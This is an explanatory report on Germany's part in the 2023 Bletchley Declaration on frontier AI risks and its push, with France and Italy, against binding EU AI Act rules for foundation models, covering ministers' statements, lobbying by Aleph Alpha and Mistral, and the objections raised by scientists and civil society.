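# Germany and the Bletchley Declaration: what it agreed to in 2023 and what it did afterwards

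## What Germany agreed to at Bletchley Park

The Bletchley Declaration is a legally non-binding statement about the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Twenty-eight countries, including Germany, and the European Union agreed to it at the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak's British government hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site north-west of London.

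Chancellor Olaf Scholz's Social Democrats (SPD) governed Germany at the time with the Greens and the Free Democrats (FDP), a liberal party close to business. Two ministers dealt with the summit. Robert Habeck, a Green, was vice-chancellor and minister for economic affairs and climate action. Volker Wissing of the FDP was minister for digital affairs and transport. Habeck's ministry and the justice ministry also led for Germany on the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, while Wissing's ministry handled AI in the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. By November 2023 the Act was in its last trilogues, the negotiations in which the European Parliament, the Council (the member states) and the Commission settle the text of an EU law.

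One dispute still open there concerned foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The final AI Act calls them "general-purpose AI models". The summit used a relative term, "frontier AI". In the UK government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), it covers general-purpose models, including foundation models, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some specialised systems that could do harm. The definition has no computing-power threshold or list of models, and nobody is responsible for deciding what it covers. The class grows as new models are released if "today" means November 2023, but includes only the few leading models if "today" means the current date.

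### The delegation and the drafting

Chancellor Scholz did not attend. Bloomberg reported on 21 October that he, Joe Biden and Justin Trudeau would stay away and that Wissing would represent Germany (*Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back*, 2023). Habeck also went, in Scholz's place.

The federal government's *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*, its written answer of January 2024 to a question from the far-right AfD parliamentary group (Drucksache 20/10148), describes the German delegation and its talks. The delegation had four members on 1 November, including Wissing, and twelve on 2 November, led by Habeck. All of them came from government. The labour and research ministries did not attend because, the government explained, research and AI's effects on work were not the main focus. Wissing discussed the G7 process,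 the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act with Nick Clegg of Meta, and international AI governance with Sam Altman of OpenAI. These talks produced no joint measures. Habeck held no formal talks with foreign companies.

The declaration was finished before the delegates arrived. Bloomberg had seen a draft in October that already contained the phrase "catastrophic harm", and officials were aiming to fix the final wording by 25 October. Two weeks after the summit, Daniela Kluckert, Wissing's parliamentary state secretary, told the Bundestag's digital committee that the participating states had been able to agree on the communiqué beforehand (*Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung*, 2023). She said the EU had collected the European positions and then negotiated with the other countries. Asked how it had been to work on the text with China, Saudi Arabia or Brazil, she replied that Germany had not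 negotiated with them directly.

Germany's influence on the wording came through the EU, and the public record does not show which phrases, if any, came from the German government. Tobias Bacherle, a Green member of the committee, asked what priorities the government had brought to the drafting. Kluckert described the EU's role but did not name any priorities.

Germany is commonly said to have "signed" the declaration, which here means that it let its name appear under a text its officials had approved. The published text carries no signatures. It ends with a list headed "The countries represented were", where Germany appears between France and India. The UK government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) uses the words "agree" and "endorsing", and quotes the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, calling the declaration an agreement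 "signed by attendees". New Zealand "joined the commitment" in October 2024, apparently just by having a line added to the web page. The declaration has no clause on ratification or entry into force, no body to monitor compliance and no penalty for ignoring it.

### What the clauses commit a government to

The declaration has no legal force, so the strength of each commitment depends on its verb, which the drafters chose with some care. The countries affirm some things, resolve to do others, and only recognise, note or encourage the rest.

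In the declaration's best-known sentence, the countries state as fact that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They name two routes to such harm, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might act against what people want from it. They single out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and add disinformation as a risk that frontier systems may amplify. They are worried because nobody fully understands these capabilities, which makes them hard to predict. Germany thus endorsed an assessment that many people in European politics still regarded as science fiction.

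In a clause that bears directly on the fight over the AI Act, the countries affirmed that developers of frontier AI, in particular of systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful", have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of those systems, to be met through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". This places responsibility on the model's developer, and not only on the company that later builds the model into a product. But the clause does not specify who checks, and a government can agree to it while holding that no law should enforce it. The next sentence is even weaker, as the countries only "encourage" all relevant actors to be transparent about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

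The countries also affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing a dozen or so issues. Regulation is one of them, alongside others such as human rights, privacy, bias and human oversight.

The signatories mostly resolve to cooperate. They will work together through existing international forums, support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, and keep up a global dialogue. On frontier risks in particular, they will intensify their cooperation to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which commits them to learning about the risks but leaves them room not to act. At the end of the declaration, the signatories look forward to meeting again in 2024. When the AfD asked whether Germany would attend, the German government said it would decide once it had a concrete invitation.

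The part of the declaration closest to a programme for governments is its agenda, which has two points. The first is a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks. The second is "building respective risk-based policies across our countries to ensure safety", which includes more transparency from private developers, ways to measure and test how safe a model is, scientific research, and "developing relevant public sector capability". "Respective" means that each country writes its own policies. "Public sector capability" means that the state should be able to do some of this work with its own staff and expertise, which makes the phrase relevant to the government's later answers to parliament about an AI safety institute. The phrase does not require an institute. An existing agency with the right people would satisfy it, and on a loose reading a research grant might too. Building no capability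 at all would be hard to reconcile with the agenda, but the declaration says only that the agenda will "focus on" these points.

The remaining clauses leave countries discretion. The countries recognise that each should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which could include sorting AI systems into classes of risk "where appropriate", and that approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. They also "note the relevance of cooperation", where appropriate, on things like shared principles and codes of conduct (rules that developers undertake to follow but that are not written into law). This is the weakest wording in the document, and it favours neither side of the European argument. Supporters of voluntary codes can point out that the declaration mentions them, but opponents can reply that the countries only noted their relevance and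 never called them a substitute for law.

The AfD asked whether the declaration's passage on national differences amounted to giving up on common worldwide rules. The German government said no and pointed to its support for the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Anna Christmann, speaking for Habeck's ministry in the digital committee, said the states had agreed that they must provide a suitable framework, which is a stronger claim than the text supports. She added that the EU was already ahead with the AI Act. By her account, Germany would meet its commitments largely through the EU, so its conduct in the AI Act trilogues is the obvious test of whether it did.

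Assessments of the declaration at the time were restrained but fair. Maximilian Mordhorst, a member of the committee from Wissing's party, the FDP, called it a minimal consensus. Irene Bertschek, an economist at the research institute ZEW, found it about as concrete as one could expect from so many different countries.

### What Germany pressed for

The German government wanted more discussion of AI's opportunities. According to a report by the news agency dpa, carried by Meta.mk, Habeck on arrival called AI primarily a major opportunity, with uses from climate protection to detecting disease. He also said that the EU wanted to regulate the use of AI because people could misuse it, and did not aim to restrict the technology itself. That distinction between a technology and its uses soon became the core of the position on foundation models that Germany took jointly with France and Italy.

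Benjamin Brake, head of the digital policy department in Wissing's ministry, took Wissing's place on the second day. He told the committee that his side had worked hard before the summit to get opportunities onto the agenda, and that the ministers' track held a session on them, where Germany talked mainly about health. Christmann said Habeck had pressed for the leaders' summary to mention opportunities at the start. Brake conceded that the summit had still been mainly about risks, some of them well in the future. Civil society groups had complained that the declaration dealt too much with distant dangers and too little with present ones. Christmann partly agreed, saying that the focus on frontier AI was important but that governments also had to watch closely what current models were doing.

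Germany's second aim was to avoid a race to regulate. Kluckert told the committee that regulation was necessary and that a *Regulierungswettlauf*, a contest in which countries outdo each other with rules, had to be prevented. Wissing had been sharper at the summit, warning that a "competition for the strictest regulation" would bring massive economic disadvantages, a remark the AfD took from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In November 2023 the EU was the jurisdiction closest to passing a comprehensive AI law, so the warning was at least partly addressed to Germany's own side.

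Habeck was more ambivalent about open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to use and modify. Daniela Brönstrup, the official who had prepared the summit for his ministry, reported that he had called open source a double-edged sword because it brings openness but can also give attackers a way in. The scientists in the room disagreed sharply about it. The declaration does not address open source, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists it among the topics for future sessions. Brönstrup expected the summit's new panel of experts to take it up.

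That panel was the only place where Germany contributed a person. The countries at the summit had agreed to support a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. Each country could nominate someone to advise him. By the time the committee met on 15 November, Germany had chosen Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists him as Germany's nominee and describes the members' task as advising Bengio on the content and promoting the findings in their own countries. Krüger was still the German government's appointed representative for the report's first interim update, according to DFKI's *First key update to the AI Safety Report*. The nomination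 did follow through, in a small way, on the promise to support scientific research on frontier safety.

### The statement on safety testing

On 2 November, the day Habeck attended, a smaller group went further than the declaration. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the British chair, records what the session agreed. The governments listed include Germany, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, but not China. The statement also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* called the deal "legally non-binding", and as a chair's statement it is formally even looser than the declaration.

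It is more specific in substance, though. Governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that someone outside the company evaluates frontier models before and after release, with attention to national security, public safety and serious harm to society. They plan, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public sector capability for testing and safety research. They also plan to share results, where they safely can, with other countries where a model will be used, and to work towards common methods and standards.

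The role in evaluation applies to models "developed within their countries". That covers many models in the United States but covered very few in Germany, since hardly any models of this class came from Europe. Reinhard Brandl of the opposition CDU/CSU told the digital committee that 73 percent of large models were American and 15 percent Chinese. The plan to invest in testing capability, however, applied to Germany in full, subject to its "circumstances".

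British officials described this more boldly than the statement warrants. The chair's summary said that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of upcoming models before their release. The statement itself records only what governments recognised and what they planned. Germany's enthusiasm was also limited. The UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) includes comments from several governments, some of them on Britain's new AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing advanced models. Canada and Japan welcomed the institute, and Singapore announced a partnership with it. Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice of the foundation of the AI Safety Institute" and looked forward to exploring possible cooperation. This reads like a literal translation of *mit Interesse zur Kenntnis nehmen*, a phrase German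 officials use when they do not want to commit themselves.

One report suggests otherwise. In the preamble to its question, the AfD group cited the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) for the claim that the German government had asked for mandatory safety tests at the summit and had "apparently" failed to get them, while the companies accepted state tests only on a voluntary basis. If this is true, Germany was among the stricter governments at Bletchley Park during the same weeks that it was resisting binding rules for foundation models in Brussels.

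The evidence that Germany demanded mandatory tests is thin. The AfD asked which positions the German representatives had taken and whether these differed from the declaration. The government answered that it had wanted to exchange views on ways of controlling risk and agree on first common approaches, and that it had succeeded. It neither confirmed nor denied a demand for mandatory tests. In the committee, Catarina dos Santos-Wintz (CDU/CSU) had asked whether, opportunities aside, the government would have liked more from the summit. Kluckert returned to opportunities and did not mention tests. The AfD's preamble is also unreliable on a related point, since it wrongly lists eight technology companies as signatories of the declaration, when they were party only to the testing statement. According to the chair's summary, "multiple participants", whom it does not name, thought voluntary commitments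 would need a legal footing in due course. A German minister may well have said something similar in a closed session, but the claim rests on a newspaper report that the government never endorsed.

Three years later Germany made the demand in public. In September 2026, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of the most capable systems (Reich, *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*, 2026). *KI unter Kontrolle* (Ben, 2026) listed Germany among the states calling for binding safety tests and independent audits. At the United Nations a few days after the leaders' call, Johann Wadephul, foreign minister under Scholz's successor Friedrich Merz, criticised the AI companies' voluntary commitments and called for better testing of models before release (ntv, *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken*, 2026).

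## The push against binding rules for foundation models, October and November 2023

In late October 2023, negotiators on the AI Act seemed close to agreeing on how to treat foundation models. Within the next four weeks, Habeck went to Bletchley Park, and Germany, France and Italy then rejected the emerging plan and circulated their own, based on self-regulation.

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for foundation models. It sorted AI by use, banning a few uses, putting strict duties on those it classed as high-risk and leaving most others alone. In 2022 the Council moved towards extending some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI, under the French and then the Czech presidency. Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for duties on every foundation model, regardless of its use. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven,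 2023) reports that the trilogue of 24 October then seemed to produce a compromise. Under this tiered approach, the most powerful models would carry stricter duties than the rest, and Parliament would give up its uniform rules.

The Spanish government, which held the Council presidency, put the tiered approach into a draft on 5 November. All providers of foundation models would have to document their models' performance and limits and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and meet auditing obligations. The negotiators still disagreed about how to define the top tier. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the law itself.

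The top tier covered much the same models as the declaration's term "frontier AI". According to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by the Brussels lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, the negotiators had in mind models beyond the state of the art whose capabilities "may not yet be fully understood". The think tank The Future Society expected the tier to include about ten providers, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

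### From Rome to the walkout

On 30 October, three days before he was at Bletchley Park, Habeck met Bruno Le Maire, the French economy minister, and Adolfo Urso, the Italian minister for enterprise, in Rome. Industry representatives from the three countries attended. *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, from the Italian Embassy in Paris, contains the joint communiqué, in which Habeck called for "an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". He added that the Act should set rules "where specific risks arise in application".

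In Rome, the ministers did not mention the tiered approach, and Le Maire still expected the coming European law to mitigate the risks. Much of the communiqué dealt with industrial policy, such as venture capital, simpler procedures for cross-border projects, and a European consortium to develop language technologies and foundation models. But in his sentence about application, Habeck had already made the argument that Germany would use against the Spanish draft.

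The disagreement became open on 9 November, when several governments spoke against any rules for foundation models in the Council's telecoms working party, a committee of national officials. A technical meeting with Parliament's representatives collapsed the next day. In *EU's AI Act negotiations hit the brakes over foundation models*, a report for the news site Euractiv, Bertuzzi traced the collapse to "large EU countries" that wanted the proposed approach withdrawn. Kohn and van Neerven, who treat the two meetings as one, report that Parliament's representatives left two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

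Kai Zenner, digital policy adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who left. He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would then have given the Act a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he was back to even odds. The IAPP named France and Germany as leading the resistance and did not mention Italy.

On Wednesday, 15 November, the Bundestag's digital committee questioned the government about the summit. Brandl of the CDU/CSU, citing press reports that Germany was resisting stronger rules for foundation models, asked what the government wanted. Christmann, speaking for Habeck's ministry, called the position very clear and said Germany wanted to separate the development of models from their use. For development, it wanted rules on transparency and some initial general information. Everything else, she said, belonged in the Act's core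 provisions on use. She thought the European Parliament's proposals on transparency pointed in a similar direction.

Two other members asked whether the summit had changed anything. Mordhorst of the FDP asked whether its results were influencing the AI Act negotiations. Christmann thought the influence ran more the other way, since the AI Act had shown other countries that they needed to have this debate, though she allowed that the discussions at the summit fed into the government's thinking. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left party asked whether the government, having endorsed the risks described in the declaration, still held that nobody outside the company should have to check high-risk AI systems for safety before they reached the market. Christmann said that it did, that this was the basic principle of the AI Act, and that she saw no need to change it. This exchange concerned high-risk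 uses and not foundation models, but it is the clearest public instance of a member of parliament confronting the government with what it had agreed to at Bletchley Park.

Three days later, on Saturday 18 November, the three governments circulated their non-paper, an informal document setting out a negotiating position. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a U-turn, while noting that the three had been distancing themselves from the Spanish approach for weeks. The non-paper reversed the Council's own 2022 position, but it was a more explicit version of what Habeck had told the press in Rome. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) expected the deal to speed up the negotiations, whereas Agence Europe thought a compromise on tiers was now becoming less likely.

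### What the non-paper proposed

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a two-page paper by the governments of Italy, France and Germany, starts from the principle that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". It therefore separates models from the general-purpose AI systems built on them, and argues that the law should apply to the systems. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) explains that the law would cover ChatGPT, the app, but not GPT-4, the model that powered it.

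The governments opposed "un-tested norms" for the models themselves and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They also rejected a two-tier approach, so the same arrangement would apply to the largest American model and the smallest European one. Developers would have to write a model card for each foundation model, describing how it works, what it can do and what its limits are. An "AI governance body" could help to write guidelines and "could check" how developers applied the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should publish any suspected violation.

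No sanctions would apply at first. If, after an observation period, developers had repeatedly broken the code's transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches, "a sanction system could then be set up", but only after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment.

"Mandatory self-regulation" is an odd phrase, and reporters interpreted it differently. Reuters' first report quoted it verbatim. A later version, Reuters' *EU AI Act*, carried by Euronews, described voluntary commitments that would bind the providers that signed up. The non-paper supports the stronger reading for the model card, which it calls the mandatory element and requires for every foundation model, but it does not explain what would make the card mandatory. Putting the duty in the AI Act would mean regulating models after all, while a developer could presumably avoid a duty found only in a code by declining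 to sign it.

### A model card without safety tests

Suppose a developer releases a foundation model with a card that lists the model's size, intended uses and known biases but omits any mention of safety testing. The developer may have run no tests, or it may have disliked the results.

This developer may not have broken any rule. Under the non-paper, a card must address "some level of transparency and security" and give the information needed to understand the model's capabilities and limits. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, appears only in a list of examples of what companies already publish, so the developer could argue that its card is adequate without it. Guidelines from the governance body might settle the question if the body existed and had written them. The declaration, by contrast, had named safety testing as one way frontier developers should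 meet their responsibility.

Even if the omission counts as a breach, somebody has to find it. The governance body may check the model card but has no duty to, and the governments gave it no power to demand the missing results or test the model itself. Otherwise, another company has to notice the omission. A competitor is well placed to do so, as is a firm that builds software on the model, because it relies on the card. The non-paper provides no channel for independent researchers or members of the public to report a breach.

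Once a company has reported the gap, the authority publishes the suspected violation, which is the only immediate consequence in the scheme. Publishing a mere suspicion could harm a young company that sells to banks and ministries, because it depends on its reputation. A dominant developer whose customers have no alternative would have less to fear.

The developer pays no fine, and the model stays on the market. If the developer now adds the test results, the matter is closed. If it refuses, the observation period continues; the governments did not specify how long. Repeated and uncorrected breaches could lead to a review, then an impact assessment, and then perhaps a system of penalties. Such a system would probably need new EU legislation and seems unlikely to apply retroactively to the original omission.

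A company that uses the model in software for screening job applicants would face the Act's binding duties for high-risk systems. It would be responsible for its product without knowing how the underlying model had performed in tests. The non-paper promises a "flow of information in the value chain", but that information would come through the model card, which in this case does not give the test results.

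A developer could test its model thoroughly, find that it gives real help to attackers, report this in its model card, and fully meet the scheme's mandatory requirement. A code of conduct could impose more, and the governments did want the codes to protect models "against abuse", but nothing in the scheme stops a release because of a bad test result.

### The government's reasons

The German government's main argument was that risk arises from how a model is used. The same language model can write advertising copy or rank job applicants, and only the second use can deprive someone of a livelihood. A regulator cannot tell from the model alone which use it will have. The AI Act had classified risk by use from the start, and duties based on a model's power would have added a second classification on a different principle. Opponents of the tiers called them, in Kohn and van Neerven's account,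 a "regulation within regulation". Wissing told Reuters, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology". He thought Europe could not otherwise compete at the top level. The argument is persuasive for hiring software but weaker for the dangers the declaration had singled out in cybersecurity and biotechnology, where the worry is what a model enables anyone to do.

The objection to untested norms was about timing. No one had much experience of regulating foundation models, the technology was changing by the month, and an EU regulation is slow to amend. Even the supporters of tiers could not agree on how to recognise the most powerful models, which supports the point. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Habeck's ministry, described the field to Reuters as not yet defined, either technologically or legally. On this view, the observation period would let regulators see which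 failures occurred before they wrote penalties for them. Habeck also worried about speed. In Rome, he said that if Europe took three and a half years over its decisions, "we will end up regulating a market that no longer exists," according to European Newsroom, a joint service of European news agencies.

The three governments also feared that Europe would regulate an AI industry it had barely begun to build. Le Maire put American investment in AI in the previous year at 50 billion euros, against 10 billion in China and 5 billion in the EU. Documentation and audit requirements cost small firms proportionally more than large ones. Christmann told the committee that Germany wanted the best conditions for developers of AI models in Europe. She also mentioned the government's long-standing support for sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies can try out AI systems.

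This concern is hard to reconcile with the rejection of tiers, because the heavier duties would have fallen mostly on American companies. The non-paper gives no reason for opposing two tiers. Reuters reported the argument that if the rules bound only the big providers, customers might trust the small European ones less and leave, so rules on conduct and transparency should bind everyone. The argument is respectable, since lighter rules can make the companies they favor look second-rate. But it implies that binding standards may benefit the companies they bind, which is not how the German government usually talked about regulation that autumn.

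The non-paper proposed that the EU's codes could follow the G7's guiding principles for developers of advanced AI. The G7 had agreed on these principles, along with a voluntary code of conduct, on 30 October, the day of the Rome meeting. The work, known as the Hiroshima process, had begun earlier in 2023 under Japan's presidency, and Kluckert told the committee that Germany had helped to start it. The code covers risks such as misinformation and violations of privacy and intellectual property, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urged developers to sign it as soon as possible. Following the G7 principles was attractive to a government that feared a race between regulators, because the United States, Japan and Britain had accepted the same text and most of the leading developers were American. The G7 code had no sanctions either, so the three governments could not use it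 as a model for enforcement.

### Whether the ministries differed

Officials denied any difference, and Brake, from Wissing's ministry, told the committee that the government spoke with one voice on AI regulation. Wissing's ministry did not formally lead on the AI Act, but Reuters described it and the economy ministry as jointly responsible for foundation models, which may better reflect how the work was done that month. The non-paper took its negotiating position from Habeck's portfolio and its proposed code from Wissing's.

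The public statements support Brake on substance. The economy ministry told Reuters that laws and state control should apply to the use of AI and not to AI itself, which is almost word for word what Wissing said. The emphasis differed somewhat, with Wissing talking about competing with the world's best and Brantner about balancing opportunities against risks. Christmann's answer on 15 November was also a little softer than the non-paper. She spoke of a *Regulierung* of transparency in the development of models, a word that suggests binding rules, and three days later the government endorsed self-regulation. The justice ministry's representative at the same meeting spoke only about facial recognition. These statements show no sign of an argument inside the coalition, and on this issue a Green economy minister and an FDP digital minister defended the same position.

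### Aleph Alpha and Mistral

Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company founded in 2019, was Germany's best-known developer of large language models. Between June and November 2023 it had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Scholz, Habeck and Wissing, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which drew on research by the German group LobbyControl. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg.

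The company joined the Bundestag's Lobbyregister (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2023), the official register of lobbyists, on 17 August, more than two months into the period covered by that count. Its first entry gave the number of staff engaged in lobbying as 51 to 60, which looks like a mistake. A later entry (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025) put the lobbying effort for 2023 at about a third of one full-time post and between 30,001 and 40,000 euros. Twelve high-level meetings are a lot for that budget, so ministers evidently needed little persuading to see the company.

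On 6 November, the day after the Spanish draft, Aleph Alpha (2023) announced that it had raised more than $500 million from a group of investors. A photograph in E3 Magazine shows Habeck with Andrulis and executives from SAP, Bosch and Schwarz Digits. The talks in Brussels broke down on 10 November.

In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications of AI models and not the models themselves. This was also the German government's position. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Aleph Alpha and Mistral had "tipped the scales". Kohn and van Neerven likewise wrote that the three governments acted under pressure from national AI companies. Both accounts are plausible, but neither cites a document or witness showing that the German government adopted the argument because Aleph Alpha made it.

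The German government could have taken the argument for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology from several sources, so its appearance in a government statement does not show where it came from. The Commission had built the 2021 proposal around uses of AI. Minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory show that Microsoft asked the Commission in March 2023 to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had argued the same before it released ChatGPT. In October, Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, comparing it to regulating the details of car production instead of running crash tests.

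The evidence of company influence is more direct in France. Cédric O, President Emmanuel Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to and lobbyist for Mistral, which was founded in the spring of 2023. In office O had called for more regulation, but by 2023 he was writing that the planned rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped to launch an open letter from 150 European companies opposing the rules. Mistral and another start-up, Dust, attended a dinner with Macron at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he could say something one week and see the highest level of the state announce it the next. A source close to the trilogues told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany had increasingly come to support the French position, so Mistral may also have influenced Germany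 indirectly, through France.

On 15 November, Joana Cotar, an independent member of the committee, told Christmann that Bengio, the head of the summit's expert panel, had accused Germany, France and others of trying to torpedo the negotiations for the sake of national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Cotar asked whether this was true. Christmann replied that Germany wanted to conclude the talks quickly and secure the best conditions for developers in Europe, and that this was the government's position "and no other". She did not mention Aleph Alpha. Her answer confirms that helping European developers was a motive, which the government had never hidden. It remains unproven whether Aleph Alpha shaped the policy or the government had already settled on it and found the company a good reason for it.

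In a statement of 12 December, Aleph Alpha (2023) welcomed late changes to the Act that were likely to prevent overregulation in some areas, but it still feared legal uncertainty for smaller providers. It soon stopped being a national champion in foundation models. In September 2024 it turned from training them to software for businesses, according to the directory Europe Alternatives' *Aleph Alpha*. MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the company signed the voluntary code that accompanies the Act's rules for foundation models. Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* explained the decision by saying that progress "does not come from resisting rules, but from engaging with them".

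## The objections, the December compromise and the law that followed

The German government heard objections to its position on foundation models before it had circulated the non-paper. On 15 November, Joana Cotar put Bengio's accusation to the digital committee and asked whether the delegation had discussed the matter with him at the summit. According to the Bundestag minutes, Christmann had not caught the name. Brönstrup said she had spoken to Bengio one-to-one, but did not say whether the AI Act had come up. Germany had just nominated Krüger to advise Bengio on his report, and Bengio was publicly opposing what Germany was doing in Brussels.

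### The scientists' letter and other protests

On 28 November, ten days after the non-paper, AI experts wrote to the German government. They warned that if the Act dropped foundation models, people would regard it as a "historic failure", a phrase quoted in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, described what appears to be the same letter and named Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, among the signatories. The Innovator also listed Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist.

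On safety, the signatories argued that only a model's developer knows its training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely weak points. Companies that build products on the model cannot fix flaws they cannot see, so nobody will deal with a risk if the developer does not. The signatories also challenged, on economic grounds, the government's claim that it was protecting small European firms. They argued that most such firms build on other companies' models and cannot afford the liability and compliance costs they would inherit from an unsafe one. They concluded that exempting the models would hold innovation back.

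They argued that self-regulation through a "vulnerable consensus" among developers was not enough, because one unsafe model could endanger the public. At a press briefing on 7 December, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, gave the example of Elon Musk, who left a voluntary arrangement at Twitter when he no longer felt like following it. Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023) contains the transcript.

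The industry association Bitkom defended the three governments. It argued that a model's size does not measure its risk, and that a developer can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of everything others build on its model. The second claim is true, and it means that rules for developers cannot replace rules for applications. But hardly anyone was proposing that they should, so the claim does not rebut the scientists' case. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who spoke alongside Hacker, compared a flawed model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead. She said it makes little sense to force every household to fit a filter and leave the spring alone, though she wanted filters as well.

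The two sides also disagreed about cost. A group of technology companies including Apple, Google and SAP backed the non-paper in a letter that asked Europe not to regulate AI "out of existence", as quoted in GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*. Hacker cited an estimate by The Future Society that a top model cost around 60 million euros to develop, and that complying with rules like Parliament's would add about one percent. He thought Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford that. The Future Society favoured regulation, and its figure applies only to very large models, but even a compliance cost several times higher would not have priced a serious competitor out of the market.

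Other protests added support more than arguments. AI4People, an initiative on AI ethics, said in *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) that it was "shocked" by the three governments and that their position represented "non-European interests". Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, issued a statement on 27 November. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), published two days later, quotes her calling "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that technology companies had promoted for years to escape accountability.

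Germany's data protection authorities came out against self-regulation on 30 November, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. In Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*, fifteen associations of authors and translators complained to Scholz, Habeck and Wissing that Germany had abandoned a consensus the member states had already reached. The German AI Association (2023), which represents AI companies, welcomed the efforts to find a way between the non-paper and Parliament's position.

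Control AI, a group that campaigns for strict regulation, published a YouGov poll in which more than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models. Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reported that over 80 percent of the 1,000 people polled in France, Germany, Italy and Spain wanted developers to be legally liable for damage. Few respondents are likely to have had a view on foundation models before the poll.

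### Parliament's terms

Parliament had a vote on the law, and its negotiators rejected the non-paper at once. On 21 November, Table.Media saw no qualified majority in the Council for statutory rules either. GZERO Media wrote that Germany, France and Italy could form a blocking minority. They had far more than the required 35 percent of the EU's population, but a blocking minority also needs at least four states, so they would have needed one more.

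Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* describes the terms Parliament had set out by 27 November. Parliament would accept a code of conduct if the law also contained some basic obligations, such as giving technical information to companies further down the chain. For models with systemic risks, it wanted binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact. Under its terms, a future AI Office could examine the documentation and evaluate the models. The Spanish presidency replied that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, and the meeting ended without progress.

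The Commission proposed a compromise text that, according to Fortune (2023), avoided the words "foundation models" but required the makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. Fortune called this "weak sauce" by Parliament's standards. Digital Watch reported that Parliament would accept codes only as a complement to transparency duties for all foundation models. So both sides could accept a code, but they disagreed over whether there should also be legal duties.

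### Whether Germany contradicted the declaration

Germany circulated the non-paper seventeen days after agreeing to the Bletchley Declaration, and observers disagreed about whether the two were consistent. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, presented them as a paradox, since world leaders had met to discuss serious risks from the next generation of foundation models and three of the governments now wanted to exempt those models and regulate everyday applications. GZERO Media saw continuity, describing the declaration as light-touch and saying the three governments had taken the same approach in the EU.

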